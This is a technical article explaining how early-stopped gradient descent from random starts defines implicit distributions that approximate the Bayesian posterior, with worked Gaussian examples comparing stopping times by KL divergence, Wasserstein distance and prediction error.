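# Early stopping of gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference

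## Background: overfitting, early stopping and the Bayesian posterior

Early stopping means halting a model's training before the training loss reaches its minimum. It is one of the oldest ways to keep a neural network from fitting noise in its training data, and it is still widely used. Most accounts treat it as a practical technique in which training stops when the error on held-out data starts to rise. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) interprets an unfinished training run as producing a sample from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution over a model's parameters after taking the data into account.

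### Training by gradient descent

A model has parameters, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on its connections. Write θ for the whole list of them. A loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits the training data. For a model of house prices it might be the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

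θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. For example, suppose a single parameter θ starts at 0, with loss (θ − 3)² and α = 0.1. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so θ moves to 0.6 after the first step and 1.08 after the second. The value that θ approaches as training continues indefinitely, in this case 3, is the converged estimate.

Training by gradient descent usually involves chance in two places. First, computing the gradient over a large dataset is slow, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a small random subset of the examples, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Second, the starting point θ₀ is usually random. Hidden units in a neural network that start with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical, so practitioners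 usually draw every weight from a probability distribution, often a Gaussian centred on zero. This is called random initialisation.

### Overfitting and the validation set

Training data contain a pattern that new data will share and noise that they will not. In the usual textbook picture, the error on the training set falls throughout training. The error on new examples also falls at first, but then rises because the later training steps mostly fit the noise, a problem called overfitting.

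In 1989 Morgan and Bourlard demonstrated overfitting in a controlled experiment, reported in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*. They assigned 64 random points in four dimensions arbitrarily to 16 classes, then added random noise to the points once to make a training set and again to make a test set. Their largest network had 128 hidden units and about ten weights for every number in the training data. After 2,000 passes through the training data, it classified 34.5% of both sets correctly. After 5,000 passes it reached 47.2% on the training set and 40.5% on the test set. By 10,000 passes the training score had risen to 91.1%, but the test score had fallen to 28.1%. Morgan and Bourlard put the standard deviation of their scores at roughly one percentage point, so the 12-point fall in the test score is unlikely to be due to chance.

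The ordinary remedy needs a validation set, a group of examples that plays no part in the gradient steps. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, gives the basic recipe:

1. Split the available data into a training set and a validation set, for instance in a ratio of two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and measure the validation error every few epochs.
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
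4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

Real validation curves are rougher than this recipe assumes. One of Prechelt's, for a small network trained on a dataset of glass samples, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, with the lowest at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have saved most of the training time and raised validation error by only 1.1%. Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems and found that slower rules lowered the error on new data by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

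Current practice mostly uses a patience rule, which ends training once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. The user keeps the checkpoint (the saved parameters) with the best score so far. *path_boost* (2026), a paper on software for a related method called gradient boosting, gives five as an example of a small patience. A value that small reacts fast to overfitting but can also end a run when the score only temporarily gets worse. There is no settled answer on which score to watch. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger one on two collections of images. For each run, they compared the test performance of the checkpoint picked by validation with that of the best checkpoint in the whole run. No validation score was best in every case. Choosing the checkpoint by the measure of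 interest, such as accuracy, often worked well when training ran to its full length first, but the same scores could do markedly worse when they also determined when training ended.

Validation also leaves less data for fitting the parameters. Because the held-out examples are used to choose the stopping point, the error on them is an optimistic estimate of the error on new data. An unbiased final estimate requires a third set of examples, the test set.

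Early stopping helps more when data are scarce. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in 1995 that, for networks that can represent the true relationship, the benefit becomes small as the number of examples grows very large, even when the best stopping time is known. Morgan and Bourlard's experiment with 64 points is at the other extreme. Their companion experiment on German speech had nearly 27,000 training examples. In that experiment, they checked performance on held-out data after every pass and stopped training when it no longer improved. A network with ten times as many weights as the best one was then only 3.1 percentage points less accurate on the test data.

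Early stopping is older than its use in neural networks. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace it to applied mathematics and to Strand's *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974), which concerns inverse problems, in which one tries to recover an unknown quantity from indirect measurements. *EarlyStopping* (2025) explains that the Landweber iteration is gradient descent on a least-squares loss, which in its standard form starts at zero. With noisy measurements, the iterates first approach the true solution and then move away from it, which specialists call semi-convergence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) therefore treats the stopping step as a regularisation parameter, a setting that controls how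 closely the solution may follow the data.

### The loss as a log-probability

A more familiar way to reduce overfitting is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss and minimise the sum completely. This penalty has an exact probabilistic interpretation.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, explains the correspondence for neural networks that predict a numerical quantity. Suppose that each observed target equals the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the observed data x given the parameters θ. Its negative logarithm is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a constant that does not involve θ, so minimising squared error maximises the likelihood. Suppose also that the prior, p(θ), which describes what one expects of the weights before seeing any data, gives each weight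 a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s². Its negative logarithm is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s², plus another constant. The penalised loss is the sum of these two negative logarithms. A strong penalty corresponds to a small s², which means a firm expectation that the weights are small. For linear models, the penalised method is called ridge regression.

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood and the prior into the posterior:

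p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator does not depend on θ, so the parameters that minimise the penalised loss also maximise the posterior density. These parameters are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax*, present this equivalence as the standard probabilistic view of how people train regularised networks today.

The denominator p(x) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. MacKay calls it the evidence and uses it to compare models and to set the strength of the penalty, which in principle makes a validation set unnecessary. In the competition in the paper's title, which involved predicting a building's energy use, MacKay found the evidence difficult to compute and ranked the networks by validation error instead. Deep networks have so many parameters that the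 evidence usually can't be calculated exactly, as Weber and colleagues note.

For example, a coin is either fair, with a 0.5 probability of heads, or biased, with a 0.8 probability, and the prior gives each possibility one half. If three tosses all come up heads, the likelihoods are 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the biased one. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.0625 and 0.256, and their sum, 0.3185, is the marginal likelihood. Dividing by this sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.196 for the fair coin and 0.804 for the biased one.

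The MAP estimate is that the coin is biased, and using that estimate alone gives a 0.8 chance of a fourth head. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.74, because the coin may still be fair. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) likewise says that, in general, a MAP estimate is not fully Bayesian because it is a single point. The posterior also contains the uncertainty around that point.

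### The variational lower bound

When the posterior is out of reach, one can look for a simpler distribution q(θ) that is close to it. This is variational inference, and it needs a measure of closeness. The standard one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(θ) − log p(θ | x)]

Here and below, E means the average over θ drawn from q, and log is the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Since log u never exceeds u − 1, the average of log(p/q) under q is at most the average of p/q − 1, which is at most zero. The KL divergence is minus the average of log(p/q), so it cannot be negative. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping q and p changes the result (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016, *Variational Inference*) and because it can be infinite (*A First Course in Monte Carlo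 Methods*, 2024).

The definition contains the posterior, which is the very thing nobody can compute. Bayes' rule gives a way round. In logarithms it reads

log p(x) = log p(θ, x) − log p(θ | x)

where p(θ, x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) is the joint probability of data and parameters. The equation holds for every θ, so it also holds on average over q, and averaging leaves the left side alone because θ does not appear there. Subtracting and adding the average of log q(θ) on the right gives

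log p(x) = { E[log p(θ, x)] − E[log q(θ)] } + KL(q ‖ p)

The expression in braces is the variational lower bound. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the bound never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, log p(x). For a given model and dataset, log p(x) is fixed, so any change to q that raises the bound lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Maximizing the bound therefore gives the best available approximation to the posterior without computing the posterior itself.

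The bound is the sum of two terms. The first, E[log p(θ, x)], is large when q puts most of its probability on parameters that fit the data and agree with the prior. The second, −E[log q(θ)], is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. For a Gaussian over one parameter with standard deviation σ, the entropy is log σ plus about 1.42. It is about 1.42 at σ = 1 and −0.88 at σ = 0.1, and it falls without limit as σ shrinks towards zero.

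For the coin, the log marginal likelihood is −1.144. Three candidates for q compare as follows.

| Weight on fair / biased | Expected log joint probability | Entropy | Lower bound | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 (the prior) | −2.068 | 0.693 | −1.374 | 0.230 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | −1.786 | 0.611 | −1.175 | 0.031 |
| 0 / 1 (the MAP estimate) | −1.363 | 0 | −1.363 | 0.218 |

A point mass at the MAP estimate has the best first term but still approximates the posterior poorly, because its entropy is zero when the parameters are discrete. With continuous parameters, the entropy of any point mass is minus infinity, and its KL divergence from a smooth posterior is infinite.

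### The missing interpretation

By 2015, weight penalties had a clear Bayesian interpretation, but early stopping did not. In slides on their paper, Maclaurin and colleagues match common training tricks with their Bayesian counterparts. They pair regularisation with MAP inference and cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data) with estimating the marginal likelihood, but put two question marks next to early stopping. Statisticians had noticed that early-stopped gradient descent on some losses gives results much like those of a squared penalty, but treating early stopping as a penalty still gives only a point estimate.

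If the training loss is the negative log posterior, up to a constant, then its minimum is the MAP estimate, and a better optimiser reaches it faster. Early stopping, however, works by ending training before the optimiser reaches that minimum. Maclaurin and colleagues ask how anyone could rationally design an optimiser to be "powerful but not too powerful".

"Early Stopping as Nonparametric Variational Inference" considers all the training runs that random starts could produce. After each number of steps, these possible runs define an implicit distribution over the parameters, and an actual run is one draw from it. Early stopping then means choosing the distribution in this sequence with the highest variational lower bound, or approximately that one when a validation set guides the choice.

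## How training from random starts defines a sequence of distributions

Suppose that in the earlier example of gradient descent, with loss (θ − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, the parameter θ starts at a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of at 0. One step gives θ₁ = 0.8θ₀ + 0.6, which is Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. After ten steps the mean is 2.68 and the standard deviation is 0.11. Each run ends at a single number, but the procedure of drawing a start and taking ten steps defines a probability distribution over that number, even if nobody runs it more than once.

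The same is true of any model. Let q₀ be the distribution of the starting parameters, and let T be the update that turns one step's parameters into the next:

θ₀ ~ q₀,  θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ)

The symbol ~ means that θ₀ is a random draw from q₀. The distribution of θₜ is qₜ, the implicit distribution after t steps. For a neural network, nobody can write down a formula for qₜ, because its shape depends on the whole loss surface. But Maclaurin and colleagues point out that one can easily draw an exact sample from qₜ by drawing a start from q₀ and running the optimiser for t steps. Variational inference, by contrast, usually uses a family of distributions with a convenient formula, such as the Gaussians, even though the posterior may have a different shape.

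Each training run therefore gives one sample from qₜ, and restarts from fresh random draws give independent samples. Averaging the predictions of several restarts estimates the average prediction under qₜ. A single run gives no information about how wide qₜ is.

This assumes that every run applies the same sequence of updates. With minibatches, the runs must use the same examples in the same order, because otherwise gradient noise adds a second source of spread.

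### Starting from the prior

Any starting distribution and any loss define such a sequence. In *Early Stopping as Nonparametric Variational Inference*, the later version of their 2015 paper, Duvenaud, Maclaurin and Adams recommend drawing the starting point from the prior and using the negative log-likelihood alone as the loss, without the penalty term that represents the prior.

Training usually lowers entropy, so it makes sense to start from a high-entropy distribution, and the prior is a natural choice because modellers normally choose broad priors. Bayes' rule also combines the prior with the likelihood. A start drawn from the prior already carries the prior information, so training only has to add the likelihood. Descending the full negative log posterior from such a start would in effect use the prior twice.

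Adding a penalty for the prior to the loss can make the distribution of trained parameters too narrow. Suppose a parameter has no effect on the predictions and its prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The data carry no information about it, so its posterior is the same Gaussian. If its starting values are drawn from the prior and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, its gradient is always zero and its distribution stays equal to the posterior. If the loss also contains the penalty θ²/2, each step of size 0.1 multiplies the parameter by 0.9, and after 50 steps its standard deviation is about 0.005 instead of 1.

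This choice also means that training converges to the maximum likelihood estimate instead of the MAP estimate, because there is no penalty. Reading an ordinary training run as approximate inference then requires treating the spread of the starting weights as a prior belief. That assumption may not hold, since practitioners usually set the spread so that training goes smoothly.

### How a step changes the entropy

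Consider a tiny region of parameter space around some point θ. One update moves it to a region around T(θ) and changes its volume by the factor |det J(θ)|. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones, and its determinant measures how much the update stretches or squeezes volume. The region holds the same probability before and after the step, so if its volume halves, its density doubles:

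qₜ₊₁(T(θ)) = qₜ(θ) / |det J(θ)|

This is the change-of-variables formula. Since entropy is the average of minus the log density, taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over θ drawn from qₜ gives the change in entropy, S:

S[qₜ₊₁] − S[qₜ] = E[log |det J(θ)|]

For gradient descent, T(θ) = θ − α∇L(θ). Differentiating once more gives J = I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At any point there is a set of perpendicular directions along which the Hessian reduces to a list of separate curvatures λ₁, λ₂ and so on, its eigenvalues. The determinant is then a product with one factor per direction, and its logarithm is a sum:

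S[qₜ₊₁] − S[qₜ] = E[log |det(I − αH)|] = E[Σᵢ log |1 − αλᵢ|]

The loss (θ − 3)² has curvature 2 everywhere. With α = 0.1, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so the entropy and the logarithm of the standard deviation both fall by 0.223 at each step. A flat direction has a factor of 1 and contributes nothing to the change in entropy. Where the curvature is negative, as at the top of a hill, the factor exceeds 1 and the distribution spreads out.

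Both effects occur on the loss surface x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, an example from *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016). It has minima at (0, −1) and (0, 1), and a saddle point between them at the origin. At the saddle, the curvature is 1 along x and −1 along y, so a step of size 0.1 shrinks a small patch of starts to 0.9 times its width in x and stretches it to 1.1 times its length in y. The patch's area falls by only 1%. Near a minimum, the curvature along y is close to 2, so the patch contracts in both directions.

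Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, observed this sequence by training 800 copies of a two-layer linear network with eight parameters. The network's loss surface has two saddle points on the way to the minimum. The copies spread out along directions of negative curvature and drew together again once the curvature there turned positive. All 800 copies started at the same point and drifted apart because of minibatch noise, so the experiment confirms the stretching and squeezing but doesn't show what happens to a broad starting distribution.

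### When two starts land on the same point

The density formula assumes that the update is one-to-one, meaning that it never moves two different points to the same place. Suppose that the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Lee and colleagues show that the update is then one-to-one whenever the step size α is below 1/L. If two points did land in the same place, the distance between them would equal α times the size of the difference in their gradients. That is at most αL times the distance, so when αL is below 1 the distance must be zero.

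Maclaurin and colleagues require that the largest curvature satisfy αλₘₐₓ < 1. On a quadratic loss, if αλ equals 1 in some direction, one step takes every start to the minimum along that direction, and the entropy drops to minus infinity. If αλ is between 1 and 2, the parameter overshoots the minimum and lands closer to it on the other side. Different starts then remain distinct, but they may not if the curvature varies.

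Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, illustrate the collapse with a one-parameter loss that equals θ² outside the interval from −2 to 2 and θ⁴/2 − 3θ² + 8 inside it. One step of size 0.5 sends every start beyond ±2 to exactly 0. A step size of 0.25 avoids that collapse because the update then maps intervals to intervals rather than to a single point. But the update is still not one-to-one, since starts at 1, about 1.56 and 4 all land on 2. When starts merge, their densities add up, and the true entropy is lower than the formula gives.

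The small-step guarantee depends on the bound L, which Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note almost never exists for neural networks. They prove a weaker result for networks built from several standard kinds of layer, including the attention layers of language models. For almost every step size, the update never maps a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. If the starting distribution has a density, the distribution after each step therefore has one too, but the theorem doesn't rule out different starts reaching the same parameters. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) likewise finds that the update is not invertible in general for the simpler problem of fitting numbers as products of parameters.

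Practical step sizes also tend to exceed the limit. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, describe a well-established pattern in networks trained on the full dataset at every step. The largest curvature rises until αλₘₐₓ is near 2, the point at which gradient descent on a quadratic would diverge, and then stays close to that level. They looked for a similar pattern in language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, using a version of the limit adapted to minibatches and the optimiser AdamW. The pattern was common, but it disappeared when the step size or the batch was small enough. Negative curvature appeared throughout training, although after the opening phase it was at most a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature. The entropy formula is exact for small steps, so it is an approximation for much of real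 training. The negative curvature also means that some directions keep stretching long after the start.

### A Gaussian example

With one parameter and a quadratic loss, everything can be worked out exactly. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ₀², and the negative log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (h/2)(θ − m)²

plus a constant. This is the loss for estimating an unknown quantity from h measurements that average m, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. More measurements mean a higher curvature h.

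Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, simplifies the algebra. From here on, t is training time, the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The parameter moves according to dθ/dt = −h(θ − m), so its distance from m shrinks exponentially. With s = exp(−ht) for the fraction of the distance that remains,

θₜ = m(1 − s) + sθ₀

Since θ₀ is Gaussian, so is θₜ, and

qₜ = N(m(1 − s), σ₀²s²)

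where N(a, b) is the Gaussian with mean a and variance b. To get the posterior, let κ = hσ₀², which measures how informative the data are relative to the prior. Bayes' rule gives

posterior = N(mκ/(1 + κ), σ₀²/(1 + κ))

The variance starts above the posterior variance and shrinks to zero during training, so at some moment the two must be equal. Setting σ₀²s² equal to σ₀²/(1 + κ) gives s = 1/√(1 + κ). The mean moves from 0 to m, so it must also pass through the posterior mean. Setting m(1 − s) equal to mκ/(1 + κ) gives s = 1/(1 + κ), the square of the previous value. Because s falls exponentially, the mean takes exactly twice as long as the variance to reach its posterior value.

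With nine measurements that average 1, and a prior variance of 1, κ is 9 and the posterior is N(0.9, 0.1).

| Training time | s | Mean of qₜ | Variance of qₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.128 | 0.316 | 0.684 | 0.1 |
| 0.256 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| No stopping | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At time 0.128 the variance is correct, but the mean has moved only about three quarters of the way to 0.9. At time 0.256 the mean is correct, but the variance is a tenth of the correct value. With an ordinary step size of 0.01, gradient descent reaches these times after about 12 and 24 steps.

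No stopping time matches both the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation. Gradient flow multiplies the mean's distance from m and the standard deviation by the same factor, s, while Bayes' rule multiplies the distance by 1/(1 + κ) and the standard deviation by 1/√(1 + κ). These two factors are equal only when κ is zero, meaning there are no data. The KL divergence can be used to choose the stopping time that gives the best overall approximation.

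### Steep and shallow directions

In a model with many parameters, the curvature of the loss can differ between directions, but the training time is the same for all of them. For a quadratic loss with its minimum at zero, Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, show that training for time t multiplies the starting parameters by the matrix exp(−Ht), where H is the Hessian of the loss. The parameters therefore shrink along each eigenvector of H at a rate set by the curvature in that direction.

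We can add to the example a shallow direction with curvature 0.09 and the same prior variance of 1. The data barely constrain this direction, so its posterior variance is 1/1.09, or 0.917. Its implicit variance falls to that value at time 0.479. By then the implicit variance in the steep direction, which has curvature 9, is 0.00018, while the posterior variance is 0.1. The implicit variance is therefore about 550 times too small, and the standard deviation about 24 times too small. The posterior is an oval about three times as long as it is wide, while the implicit distribution is then 71 times as long as it is wide. The mean in the shallow direction does not match the posterior mean until time 0.957, when the variance in the steep direction is about three million times too small.

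Maclaurin and colleagues call such shapes "low-entropy filaments". The narrowing is so extreme because the ratio of the two variances grows exponentially with training time, as exp(2(h₁ − h₂)t), where h₁ and h₂ are the steep and the shallow curvature. In the posterior, the ratio is only (1 + κ₁)/(1 + κ₂).

Stopping earlier avoids the filament in this example. At time 0.128, when the steep direction has the right variance, the variance in the shallow direction is 0.977, only 6.5% too large. The means are less accurate. In the shallow direction, the mean has moved about 1% of the way from zero to its best-fitting value, whereas the posterior mean lies 8% of the way along.

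Duvenaud and colleagues suggest changing the update by subtracting g₀ tanh(g/g₀) from each component g of the gradient, where g₀ is a threshold that the user sets. This reduces components much larger than g₀ by only about g₀, but shrinks those much smaller than g₀ almost to zero. A parameter close to its optimum then nearly stops moving, so runs from different starts stay apart for longer.

Belrose and Scherlis measured how training deforms a small ball of starts in an actual network with 4,810 parameters, trained to classify images of handwritten digits until its training loss was close to zero. They computed the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, which show how much training grows or shrinks a slight change to the start in any direction. About 3,000 directions barely changed, around 750 shrank, and some 500 grew, a few of them by orders of magnitude. Most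 of this network's directions are therefore closer to the parameter with no influence on the predictions, which keeps its prior, than to the steep or shallow direction. The measurement describes the neighbourhood of one start, and the counts alone don't determine whether the total volume rose or fell.

### Several minima

A quadratic loss has one minimum, but the loss of a neural network usually has many. Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starts from which training converges to it. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a step size below 1/L, gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a saddle point from which some direction leads downhill. In the two-minimum surface above, only starts with y = 0 lead to the saddle point. The rest of the distribution splits, and each part contracts around its own minimum.

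Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about this limit in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. For gradient flow on a loss with countably many minima, and under some technical conditions, the implicit distribution converges to a set of point masses, one at each minimum. Each point mass is weighted by the probability that q₀ gives to the basin of its minimum.

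These weights can be far from the posterior ones. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and the likelihood has two equally narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, with the boundary between the basins at 0. Half of all starting points lead to each peak. If the likelihood at 1 is nine times as high, the posterior puts about 90% of its probability there, but the runs still split evenly because gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Lowering the loss by the same amount throughout one basin raises that basin's posterior probability without changing any slope inside it.

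Early stopping can't correct this error under gradient flow. A path never leaves the basin it starts in, so the probability in each basin stays the same as under q₀ throughout training. The stopping time controls only how narrow the distribution becomes within each basin. Large steps or gradient noise can carry a run across a boundary, but nothing in plain gradient descent makes these crossings bring the basin probabilities closer to the posterior's.

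## Why an intermediate distribution can beat the converged estimate

No stopping time in the Gaussian example gets both the mean and the variance right, so choosing one requires a single measure of how far qₜ is from the posterior. If that measure is KL divergence, the best stopping time is the one with the highest variational lower bound.

### Fit gained and entropy lost

The lower bound is the expected log joint probability, here called the fit, plus the entropy. With nine measurements that average 1 and a prior variance of 1, qₜ is N(1 − s, s²), where s = exp(−9t) is the fraction of the distance to the converged estimate that remains. The log joint probability of the data and θ is a constant minus 5(θ − 0.9)². Leaving out the constant and averaging over qₜ gives

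fit = −5[s² + (s − 0.1)²]

entropy = log s + 1.419

On this scale the log marginal likelihood is −0.23, and the KL divergence is the gap between that number and the bound. All values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Training time | s | Fit | Entropy | Lower bound | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −9.05 | 1.42 | −7.63 | 7.40 |
| 0.077 | 0.5 | −2.05 | 0.73 | −1.32 | 1.09 |
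| 0.154 | 0.25 | −0.43 | 0.03 | −0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.256 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.512 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −3.19 | −3.23 | 2.99 |
| No stopping | 0 | −0.05 | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ |

At the start, training improves the fit by 171 nats per unit of time and lowers the entropy by 9. The entropy keeps falling at that rate because the curvature of the loss is 9 everywhere, but the gain in fit slows as the runs approach the minimum, where the gradient is small. The bound peaks when the two rates are equal, which happens when 20s² − s = 1. The positive solution is a standard deviation of s = 0.25, reached at time 0.154, or after about 15 steps of size 0.01. The implicit distribution is then N(0.75, 0.0625), while the posterior is N(0.9, 0.1).

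The existence of a peak does not depend on the Gaussian algebra. Suppose training starts from the prior and follows gradient flow on the negative log-likelihood. The bound equals the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence of qₜ from the prior. At time zero the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so it initially changes much more slowly than the expected log-likelihood, which rises at a rate equal to the average squared length of the gradient. Training therefore raises the bound at first, unless the gradient is zero everywhere.

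Late in training, the loss of entropy outweighs the gain in fit. For small steps, the entropy falls at a rate equal to the sum of the curvatures, averaged over the runs. If the runs converge to a minimum that curves upwards in every direction, this rate approaches a positive constant, while the gradient and any further gain in fit go to zero. The bound then falls without limit, so its highest point lies between the start and convergence. The argument fails when the loss has flat directions, because the runs then never shrink to a point.

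Even the best stopping time can give a poor approximation in the directions that the data determine most firmly. With several independent directions, the KL divergences add up, but all the directions share one stopping time. Suppose we add the shallow direction from the previous section, with curvature 0.09, and let its best-fitting value also be 1. At time 0.154 it adds only 0.003 nats, so the best time hardly moves. With 1,000 such directions, the best time becomes 0.286. By then the standard deviation in the steep direction is 0.076, about a quarter of the correct value, and the total KL divergence is about 3.0.

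### The infinite divergence of a point mass

Any stopping time in the table beats full convergence, which ends in a point mass. This seems to conflict with the common description of MAP estimation as variational inference restricted to point masses. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a thesis on uncertainty in deep learning, explains that this description is not strictly well defined because every point mass has an entropy of minus infinity.

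Among Gaussians of one fixed, very small width, the centre that minimises the KL divergence is the one with the highest expected log posterior density, because the entropy is the same for every centre. As the width shrinks, this centre approaches the MAP estimate. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) proves this for posteriors that are positive everywhere and whose log density is continuous and grows at most quadratically. The MAP estimate is therefore the best place to put a point mass in this limit, but that doesn't make the point mass a good approximation, since the divergence goes to infinity as the width shrinks, wherever the centre is.

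The converged estimate's score is infinite only if numbers have unlimited precision. *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) calls the entropy of a point mass an "infinite constant" and notes that it is finite on a computer. A stored number stands for a small interval, and the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width ε is log ε. If ε is 10⁻⁷, roughly the spacing of single-precision numbers near 1, the converged estimate in the example has a KL divergence of about 15.9 nats. If ε is 10⁻¹⁶, as in double precision, it is about 36.7. Switching from single to double precision more than doubles the apparent error without changing any practical conclusion about θ.

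Beating the converged estimate is also a very low standard. The prior has a KL divergence of 7.40, so by this measure ignoring the data is better than training to convergence. By time 1, when qₜ has a mean of 0.9999 and a standard deviation of about 0.0001, the KL divergence has risen back to 7.40, so stopping any later is worse than not training at all.

In Maclaurin and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration, the implicit distribution collapses early onto a small part of the posterior and then mostly shrinks. They acknowledge that the intermediate distributions need not be particularly good approximations, only better than the point masses at convergence. Any distribution with a finite KL divergence from the posterior meets that standard, because a point mass's divergence is infinite.

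### A distance that stays finite

A more demanding test needs a measure that is finite for point masses, such as the 2-Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the square of this distance is the smallest possible average squared distance that the grains travel when we rearrange one pile into the other.

A Gaussian over one parameter can be plotted as a point, with its mean on the horizontal axis and its standard deviation on the vertical axis. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two such Gaussians is the straight-line distance between their points (Wu, 2026, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*).

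In this plane, the training run is a straight line from the prior at (0, 1) to the converged estimate at (1, 0). The posterior is at (0.9, 0.316), a little to one side of the line. The squared distance from qₜ to the posterior is

(s − 0.1)² + (s − 0.316)²

The squared distance is 1.28 at the start and 0.11 at convergence. It is lowest, at 0.023, when the training time is 0.174 and s is about 0.21. The KL divergence reaches its minimum slightly earlier, when the squared distance is 0.027.

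So the advantage of stopping early does not depend on the infinite penalty. At convergence, the mean has gone past the posterior mean and the standard deviation is too small, so stopping slightly earlier reduces both errors. This holds for any number of measurements and any Gaussian prior in this one-parameter model. But whether the prior beats the converged estimate depends on which of the two measures is used. By Wasserstein distance, the prior is far worse, and only stopping times after about 0.097 beat convergence.

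In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) show that a small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate means or variances. They construct pairs of distributions with a KL divergence below 0.12 in which the posterior variance exceeds the approximate variance by an arbitrarily large factor. In other pairs, the divergence stays below 0.9 but the means are arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations apart. These examples use skewed or heavy-tailed distributions, so errors this extreme do not occur in the Gaussian case. However, if the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and so do the standard deviations of each parameter.

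The Wasserstein distance has its own weakness: it depends on units. Huggins and colleagues point out that doubling the scale of the parameters doubles the distance, while the KL divergence stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. A change of units doesn't affect the best stopping time when there is only one parameter, but when there are several, expressing one of them in smaller units gives its errors more weight and can change the best time.

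### Closeness to the posterior and good prediction

Most people stop training early because they want better predictions, and a distribution can be close to the posterior without predicting well. Suppose that one has to give a single value for θ and that the cost is the squared error. According to the posterior, the best answer is 0.9, with an expected squared error of 0.1 that no answer can avoid. If the answer comes from one training run, its expected error exceeds that minimum by

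s² + (s − 0.1)²

The first term comes from the spread between runs and the second from the error in their mean. The excess is 0.085 at time 0.154, where the KL divergence is lowest, and 0.010 at convergence. Including the unavoidable 0.1, the expected error is 0.185 for one run stopped at the KL optimum and 0.110 for the converged estimate, so the stopped run predicts considerably worse.

The formula is the fit term from the lower bound divided by −5, without the entropy term. A wide distribution represents uncertainty well, but a single draw from it has the random error without representing the uncertainty. The best time to stop a single run is when the fit peaks, at s = 0.05, which takes about 32 steps of size 0.01 instead of 15. The excess is then 0.005. Stopping early still helps, but it lowers the total expected error by less than 5% compared with full convergence.

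That gain is also an average over the possible true values. If the true value is 1 or more, a single run does best at full convergence. Some early stopping helps if the true value is below 1, which has a posterior probability of 62%. If the measurements had averaged exactly 0, the prior mean, early stopping would add spread to the distribution without moving its mean, so full convergence would be best for a single run.

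Averaging the answers of infinitely many runs removes the spread and leaves an excess of (s − 0.1)². This is zero at s = 0.1, where the mean of qₜ equals the posterior mean.

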